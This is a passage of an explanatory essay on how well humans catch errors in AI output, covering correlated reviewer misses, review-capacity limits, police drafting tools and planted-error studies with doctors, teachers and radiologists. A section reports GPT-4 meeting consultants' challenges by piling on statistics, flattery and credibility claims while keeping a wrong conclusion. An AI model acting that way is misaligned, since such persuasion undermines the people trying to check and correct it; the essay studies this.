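Two reviewers' misses usually aren't independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If they were independent and each reviewer missed 40% of errors, both would miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. In the first row of the table, that would cut the number of bad letters going out from 20 to eight. When the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, more than eight will go out.

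Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are visible on the page, such as a total that doesn't add up, and that each reviewer catches 90% of those. The other 25, such as invented citations, look normal, and each reviewer catches 30% of them. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. After one review, an average of 20 errors remain, 2.5 visible and 17.5 hidden. After a second review of the same kind, 0.25 visible and 12.25 hidden errors remain. So 12 or 13 bad letters go out rather than eight, and nearly all of them contain hidden errors.

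If the second reviewer is replaced by an assistant who doesn't read the letters but looks up every citation, and so finds 90% of the hidden errors, about four bad letters go out. Working alone, the assistant would catch fewer errors than the second reviewer, but adding the assistant reduces the number of bad letters that go out far more, because the assistant finds the errors the first reviewer misses.

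*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes a case from the US state of Georgia in which a lawyer filed a document that cited non-existent cases, and the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. Two legally trained readers with separate responsibilities missed the same error, though one case can't show how often this happens.

Studies of AI reviewers also favour combining different checks over repeating the same one. *RTLReviewBench* advises teams to combine different models, or to settle disagreements by simulating the chip, instead of asking one model several times. In the study of models that review answers, models reviewing their own work needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. A firm that uses an AI checker alongside a person should therefore ask which errors the checker catches that the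 person misses, as well as how many it catches overall.

### When there is more to check than time to check it

So far the detection rate has been a property of the reviewer, but it also depends on how much time the reviewer has. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito expresses this as a constraint:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total available time. If a firm has 2,000 letters to review (V), each needs an hour (L), and its reviewers have 1,200 hours (C), they can cover 60% of the load. Either 800 letters go out unread or each letter gets 36 minutes instead of 60. In both cases the detection rate falls, but the log still contains 2,000 approvals.

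Two AI systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that compares products by accuracy alone could underestimate how much review time it will need.

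The best evidence that lack of time makes review more lenient predates generative AI. US patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted to a higher pay grade. For artificial intelligence applications, a GS-7 examiner had 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner had 23.4. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through such promotions. As their time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points.

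Patent examination defaults to approval, as passive review does, because an examiner must grant an application unless they give a reason to refuse it. Rejecting therefore takes more work than granting, so an examiner who is short of time will tend to grant. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, and Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience, so easier applications or greater experience are unlikely to explain why examiners with less time grant more. Promotions to the highest grades also give examiners more freedom to sign off their own work, but some earlier promotions cut their hours without giving them that freedom.

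A higher grant rate doesn't prove that the extra patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they support this with the finding that owners renewed the extra patents less often and later patents cited them less. Their study is strong evidence that reviewers with less time approve more, and indirect evidence that the extra approvals are worse.

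Naito then asks how long an institution can keep up if its load grows every year. Suppose the load V × L grows at a compound rate g, while reviewers' time grows by a fixed amount each year, equal to a share a of the original staff. If the institution starts with s times as much time as it needs, it runs out of time in the year t for which

(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + a × t)

Taking logarithms of both sides shows why such a year must come. The left side, t × ln(1 + g), grows at a constant rate. The right side, ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t), grows more and more slowly, so the left side eventually overtakes it however large s and a are.

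If the amount of material to review grows 30% a year, an institution that starts with twice the reviewer time it needs and hires no one else will run short after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Adding 10% of its original staff every year extends this to about 3.9 years, and doubling the staff again would add roughly another three. Halving the growth rate to 15% helps more than the yearly hiring, because it extends the original 2.6 years to about five. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much material enters review, for example by capping submissions per person, rather than relying on more reviewers alone.

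The proof is sound under its assumptions, but an institution never runs out of review time if that time compounds at least as fast as the load. A firm that charges for each letter might well be able to hire in proportion to its work. Naito acknowledges this exception but considers it unrealistic for trained reviewers when AI drives the volume. The evidence for sustained growth in the load is also thin. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and trade press linked the surge to AI drafting, but a single month's increase doesn't show that growth will continue at a compound rate.

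Naito calls the constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". Nobody has measured how much detection falls when the load exceeds the time available, and there is no direct evidence that the time needed per item is growing. In Naito's simulations, the proposed limits delay overload by a median of three years, but the input ranges are assumed, and the advantage mostly disappears if people learn to get around part of the scheme within about six years.

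The growth argument also applies mainly to institutions that can't control how much work arrives, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Naito excludes hospitals whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls the caseload. The law firm likewise decides how many letters to produce, so it can treat V × L ≤ C as a planning rule and stop when its reviewers run out of time. But the firm has a commercial reason not to, because it bought the system to produce more letters or to spend less time on each.

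### Checking uses up the time saved

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this obstacle is built into the arrangement. When a narrow AI system produces a risk score, the reviewer adds information that the system lacks rather than redoing the calculation. But a language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own work. To find an error in the summary, the reviewer must either already know the right answer, which makes the summary unnecessary, or work it out from the file, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save. They conclude that an organisation can't have both the full saving in work and full oversight.

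Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said that colleagues using it spent 82% less time on police reports. In Manchester, New Hampshire, the average report took about 55 minutes before the department tried the product. Cutting that by 82% would leave roughly ten minutes to request the draft, fill in the gaps, read it and correct it, which is too little time to also compare it with a long recording.

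*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Manchester that randomly assigned 85 officers to write reports with or without Draft One. Across 755 reports, it found no significant difference in the time taken. The officers' training had repeatedly stressed careful checking, so they may have spent any time Draft One saved on checking. But the trial measured only how long each report took, so it can't show how the officers spent that time or how many errors they caught.

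Other trials had similar results. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after three months, and EFF reports that the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) evaluated a different tool, for drafting witness statements, at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, and the ACLU reports that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. The same ACLU article cites a study in which AI note-taking saved clinicians only about 13 minutes per eight hours of appointments. Newer models may need fewer corrections than these did, but comparing a draft with a recording takes just as long when the draft is correct.

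The argument is weaker where checking takes much less time than producing, such as when someone only has to confirm that a cited decision exists. The time budget below, again with invented figures, illustrates this for the letter with eleven citations. Writing the letter without AI takes 300 minutes, and each row adds a check to the ones above.

| Work done on the AI draft | Added minutes | Total minutes | Minutes saved | Errors it can reveal |
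|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the draft and read it | 40 | 40 | 260 | Visible slips and contradictions |
| Look up all eleven decisions | 22 | 62 | 238 | Invented decisions |
| Read the relevant part of each | 165 | 227 | 73 | Real decisions that don't support the argument |
| Repeat the search for decisions | 90 | 317 | −17 | Important decisions left out |

Relins and Birks are right about the last row, where the firm would have done better to write the letter itself, but wrong about the second, where 22 minutes of work removes the best-known kind of hallucination and keeps most of the saving. An approval record marked only "reviewed" could refer to any of the four rows.

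Checks that take little effort also have limits, because they confirm only what they test. Relins and Birks point to a 2025 test in which AI-written code often passed its automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

Checking also takes little effort for someone who already knows the facts. An officer who was at the scene can compare the draft with memory without replaying the whole recording. This answers part of the dilemma, because the officer still needs a written report and the draft saves typing it. But Stanley warns that later information can alter a person's memory of an event, and recommends that officers give their own account before they see the recording. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may remember its version of events, and would then be checking the draft against a memory shaped by it.

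## What professionals catch when errors are planted

Since 2023, several research groups have planted errors in AI output, or in what they presented as AI output, and given it to working professionals to review. Most of the experiments involved doctors. The experiments give the best available figures for detection rates, and some also test whether training, experience or feedback makes people better at catching errors.

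### Doctors checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, simulated the review of AI-drafted replies to patients, which many American doctors now do every day. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit or send unchanged. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

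Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the last error.

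Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. They did not do much better on the misspelling, which was visible on the page, than on the two missed emergencies, which they could find only by comparing the reply with the patient's message and noticing what was missing. Some may have seen the misspelling and thought it harmless. The count also includes any physician who changed the relevant passage without correcting the error.

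Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each flawed draft but left the error in. In a log of edits, these physicians would appear to be correcting the AI's work, so a count of corrections can mislead a manager even when reviewers are reading and changing the text.

One physician caught all four errors, which might reflect unusual care or just luck. If all 20 physicians had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

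After the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Six physicians did not call the drafts accurate, yet at least five of them had sent a reply with an error in it. Like the students in Skitka's cockpit study, they doubted the machine but still missed some of its mistakes.

This is the closest test so far of passive review of generated text. The physicians worked on finished prose, most of it sound, in a format they knew from their jobs, and nothing required them to check it before sending. A doctor could catch the errors from the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge. An invented court decision would be harder to catch, because a lawyer can't recognise it as invented without looking it up.

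Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The experiment can't confirm this, since every physician saw the same proportion of flawed drafts. It also didn't include physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot without a draft.

### Doctors with training in AI

Many organisations would respond to such a result by training their reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

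Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary medical references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

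According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, their leading diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

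These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed cases. So the physicians usually reached the right answer despite the wrong advice, a better result than in Biro's experiment. But they had over twelve minutes per case and were asked to make their own diagnosis, and some never consulted the AI.

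The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it included no untrained physicians for comparison. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune.

The same mistakes might do as much harm if they came from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Distrusting all AI advice is not an obvious cure, because physicians would then reject good advice along with the bad.

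Because the researchers assigned physicians to the two groups at random, it is reasonable to conclude that the planted errors caused the lower scores. But both groups had AI, so the 14-point gap is the difference between getting good advice and getting partly bad advice. The trial can't show how much of that gap was harm compared with having no AI. If physicians without AI would have scored 73%, the partly bad advice left them no worse off, and the good advice improved their work. If they would have scored 85%, the good advice added nothing and the whole difference was harm. The trial also can't show whether a colleague's errors would have done the same harm, because no group received the errors from a person.

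When a hospital relies on its physicians to stop AI errors, a wrong recommendation that gets past them affects the patient whether they trust AI too much or trust all advice too much. The cause matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. If people give too much weight to advice from any source, a course on the faults of language models addresses only part of the problem.

A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, did include physicians without AI, but it had no planted errors. Fifty American physicians worked through complex cases, and half of the physicians had access to the older model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, which is about what the physicians with access would have scored if they had copied its answers.

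The physicians in that trial did not defer to the AI, and they might have done better if they had. Nobody measured why they gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Together, the two trials suggest that physicians have trouble telling good advice from bad, and that urging them to trust AI more or less would not fix this.

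### The same mistake from a machine or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat a machine's mistakes differently from a person's. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed the mark on a piece of student work, using a checklist that showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, but the fair mark was 8 in the version with four correct parts and 2 in the version with one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

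When the suggested 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. That is a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the teachers' marks were off by 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference well within the range of chance.

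The suggested mark was 3 points off. The teachers corrected roughly half of that error when the mark was too harsh and more than a third when it was too generous, which doesn't fit the idea that reviewers simply defer to AI. The AI label made them less willing to correct a harsh mark but had no clear effect on how they treated a generous one. An organisation that plants only one kind of error could therefore misjudge its reviewers. For example, a bank that tests whether staff notice when an AI system approves bad loans would not learn whether they notice when it rejects good ones.

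The label also explains only a small part of what the teachers failed to correct. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and had a list of the right and wrong answers, they left nearly half of the error in place. Some of this may have been deliberate, since teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when marking. That might justify giving a weak answer more than 2, but it hardly explains giving a good answer less than 8. A more likely reason is that they anchored on the suggested mark, which can happen whether the mark comes from a colleague or a machine.

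In an interview in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The paper attributes this to harshness making the AI seem competent and responsible. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even in the harsh version. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

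The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they do not suggest that staff who are comfortable with technology make safer reviewers.

### Whether experience protects

An older experiment tested whether specialist experience helps. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI system. In fact the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

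| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still got most of those images wrong. An organisation that tests its reviewers only on correct outputs could conclude that a junior reviewer is as good as a senior one.

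The figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in a real clinic, which would soon stop using an AI system that was wrong on 12 images out of 40. They also lack a baseline, because the radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest.

A later eye-tracking study did include a baseline, with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examining 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The same people read the same cases, so the 32-point drop is good evidence that the AI's failure to mark those cancers led readers to miss some they could have found. With the AI on, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect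 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors.

AI can still improve screening overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and did 44% less reading. Sánchez counts the trial among the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. Skitka's students showed the same pattern. They did better overall with their computer aid but much worse on the few events it got wrong.

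### Whether seeing the outcome helps

None of the reviewers in these experiments found out whether they had been right. With feedback, they might learn to distrust a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. After every decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

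In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for patients labelled as highly sensitive and for the others. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the doctors gave it to 89% of the first group and only 56% of the second. The average doctor therefore left about ten more patients untreated in the second group, which meant about five fewer recoveries.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. At the end, both sets of doctors rated how effective the drug had been on a scale from 0 to 100:

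| | Correct rating | Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the drug works | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: the drug does nothing | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors' ratings followed the AI's labels and hardly changed with the drug's effect. One group's rating of 51 was close to the correct answer of 50, but the other doctors gave almost the same rating to a drug that had no effect, so the first group's accuracy isn't good evidence that they had learned something.

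Following the labels also deprived the doctors of the evidence they needed. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Document reviewers can end up in a similar position, because a firm that never drafts a letter without AI has nothing to compare its AI-drafted letters with.

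In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how they gave out the drug. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, although it did not present the classification as the work of an AI. That again suggests that people give too much weight to an authoritative label, whether or not it comes from a machine.

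Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible at first. The disease and the drug were unfamiliar, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They were not told whether anyone had validated the system. This is a good defence of the early decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, when doctors judged the drug's effect after seeing results from 60 patients. In a hospital, though, doctors could also consult medical histories, published trials and colleagues, so the experiment probably makes them look less able to correct a bad system than they are.

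### How the designs affect the figures

The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what the researchers compared the results with.

| Task | AI outputs with a planted error | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | None |
| Diagnosis by trained physicians | 3 of 6 | The same cases with error-free AI advice |
| Marking student work | 1 of 1 | The same wrong mark from a colleague |
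| Rating mammograms | 12 of 40, after ten correct ones | Other images with correct suggestions |
| Prescribing a new drug | A false classification throughout | The drug's true effect |

All of these error rates are far above the few per cent that a reviewer might meet in practice. Rarer errors are harder to find, so the same professionals would probably catch a smaller share at work. However, the experiments can overstate total harm because they include so many errors. The average physician in Biro's experiment sent between two and three flawed replies out of 18. With an error rate of 2% and the same detection rate, a physician would send about one flawed reply in every 75.

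The kind of error matters as well as the number. If researchers plant errors that are subtler than real ones, they will underestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. Subtlety probably doesn't explain the results for the misspelled medicine or the student marks, where the evidence was on the page. It could have affected the diagnosis trial more, because the researchers wrote those errors to be clinically significant and the recommendations around them still had to sound plausible.

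Small samples make the figures imprecise but don't bias them. Biro's physicians made about 80 decisions on flawed drafts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of roughly 24% to 45%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 80 decisions came from only 20 people and concerned only four errors. Publication may add bias, since journals are more likely to be interested in a small study that finds doctors missing most errors than in one that finds them doing well. Goulas and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had over a thousand participants, so neither problem affects their main result much.

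Participants may have taken less care in the simulations than they would at work because no patient or student could come to harm. If so, the experiments understate what professionals catch. But participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers, which tends to make people more careful. Complacency develops mainly when other work competes for attention, and participants had no such work, which probably makes the results too favourable. It is not clear which of these effects is larger.

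The age of the models matters less than it might seem. The trained physicians used ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so physicians using a better model would have had the same errors to catch. Newer models mainly make errors less often. If that leads reviewers to check their output less, figures from older models overstate what reviewers would catch with current ones, though nobody has repeated these experiments with current models.

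A study with no group working without AI can still measure how often professionals catch errors, but researchers need to know how people do without AI to find out whether it made the work worse. A comparison with perfect AI advice will usually exaggerate the damage, because it counts the loss of good advice as harm. Some of Biro's physicians might have missed the signs of a blood clot in a reply they wrote themselves. In that case the AI draft did not make their care worse, but their review of it still failed to protect the patient.

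## Whether making review active helps

If reviewers miss errors because nothing requires them to check, the obvious remedy is to require it. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and the results depend heavily on what the reviewer has to do.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer, and any disagreement between the two is a reason to look again. This is a form of cognitive forcing, making people think before they accept a suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), medicine and aviation used it before AI developers did, in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

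The best-known evidence that active review helps comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it picked out the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

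| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people who had no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that making a judgement first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

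Forcing also left accuracy across all meals almost unchanged, so the gain on the AI's errors must have come with a loss on the meals it got right. Based on the averages in the table, participants found the right ingredient in roughly 72% of those meals when they saw the AI's suggestion at once, and in 67% with forcing. Forcing is still worthwhile if an uncaught error does much more harm than a needless correction.

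People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking improved on the whole task when the AI was wrong, while others clearly improved only at spotting the ingredient. The participants were all online workers doing an unfamiliar task for about 15 minutes, so the result needed testing with professionals.

In November, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) reported a test of active review in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and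 none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

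In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. Their 58% accuracy in that block is therefore also their detection rate. This is higher than the one-third rate for Biro's physicians, but participants would have caught about half the errors by guessing at random.

The evidence that judging first did harm is weaker. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block, calculated from the published averages, is about −2 to 27 percentage points. These figures make a real benefit from judging first unlikely, but the true difference could be close to zero.

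In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy stayed steady throughout, but participants' confidence ratings for those judgements fell. They were disagreeing more and more often with a system they believed to be 96% accurate, which could mean that the system had got worse or that they had. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many doubted themselves and gave up correct answers, which may explain why the remedy failed. If so, an organisation that asks reviewers to judge first should also be careful about how it advertises the system's accuracy.

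### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues point out that nobody can call oversight effective without defining success, and they propose two possible tests. One is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The other is whether they do at least as well as the person would alone.

When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants were about nine points less accurate than the AI alone. They must have overturned at least 9% of its correct recommendations, and as many as 21% if they also caught all its errors. When the AI was less reliable, participants did better than it did but worse than unaided listeners, so they were only a partial safeguard, and the hospital would have been better off without the AI.

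Beating the AI alone becomes harder as models improve. If f is now the share of sound outputs that a reviewer turns into wrong ones, the reviewer improves on the AI only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

At an error rate of 3%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors still makes things worse overall if they spoil more than about 1.5% of the correct outputs. False alarms do less harm in document review than in listening to heart sounds, because a lawyer who doubts a genuine citation can look it up and leave it in, losing a few minutes.

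The experiment has several limits. Reliability fell quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real fault might be slight or intermittent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of the fall in accuracy, because unaided accuracy did not drop significantly, but it may have contributed to the gap between the groups. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other work to do.

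### Reading the AI's explanation

An explanation should help a reviewer by exposing the bad reasoning behind a bad answer, but only if the reviewer examines it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly don't examine each explanation, because doing so takes too much effort. People may instead take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how AI recommendations, with and without written rationales, affected 228 people screening 48 entries to a global health ideas competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community volunteers. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation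 with a written rationale. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. Adding the rationale made people more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not further improve their decisions. People agreed more often with rationales that were more persuasive and consistent.

A later version of the paper reaches a harsher conclusion, that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules a bad recommendation (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Evaluators who read rationales rejected more of the ideas that an expert panel would have kept.

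However, the rationales may have had little overall effect on agreement with the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post about the study, reports roughly 75% agreement both with and without rationales, compared with 54% among people who never saw the AI's recommendations. By those figures, seeing a recommendation affected agreement much more than reading a reason for it, and the rationales caused harm mainly among the rejections. The experiment also counted disagreement with four experts as an "error", because nobody knows which ideas would have succeeded.

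*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, offers a plausible mechanism. Participants reviewed an AI system's advice on hospital shift plans. They welcomed the system's explanations, but spent more time looking at them and less at the plan they were deciding on. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. A lawyer could likewise spend five minutes reading a model's account of why a case supports the argument instead of reading the case, even though the model can write an equally clear account of a case that doesn't exist.

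### Questioning the AI

Questioning a model may not expose a wrong answer, because the model may keep defending it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and claims to credibility. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants.

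These findings describe the model's replies, not how often questioning led a consultant to accept a wrong answer or whether consultants who checked the figures elsewhere would have done better. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is sensible for any model, because a second reply from the system that made the mistake is not independent evidence.

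Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on how well questioning works in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants then discussed each question with an older OpenAI model and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and had received tips on how to cross-examine it. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

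Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model's first answers were right 75% of the time. The participants learned from the model but would have done slightly better by copying its first answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model first answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the 192 errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning may work less well on future models whose wrong answers are consistent.

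Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the others (73% versus 69%), but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Unlike a rationale, which supports only the answer the AI has chosen, this design also gives the reader the case against it. The result is promising but tentative, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. The participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right.

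### Seeing a signal about where to look

A confidence signal doesn't require reviewers to do anything, but it can guide their checking. The simplest is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the experiment with meals, some participants saw this estimate whenever the AI was unsure. They did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes more encouraging experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its estimated probability of being right, and 16.2% when they read its explanation. The researchers warned of a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper. In an August 2026 revision, they kept the figures but reported that the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance,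 and concluded that no single kind works for every task.

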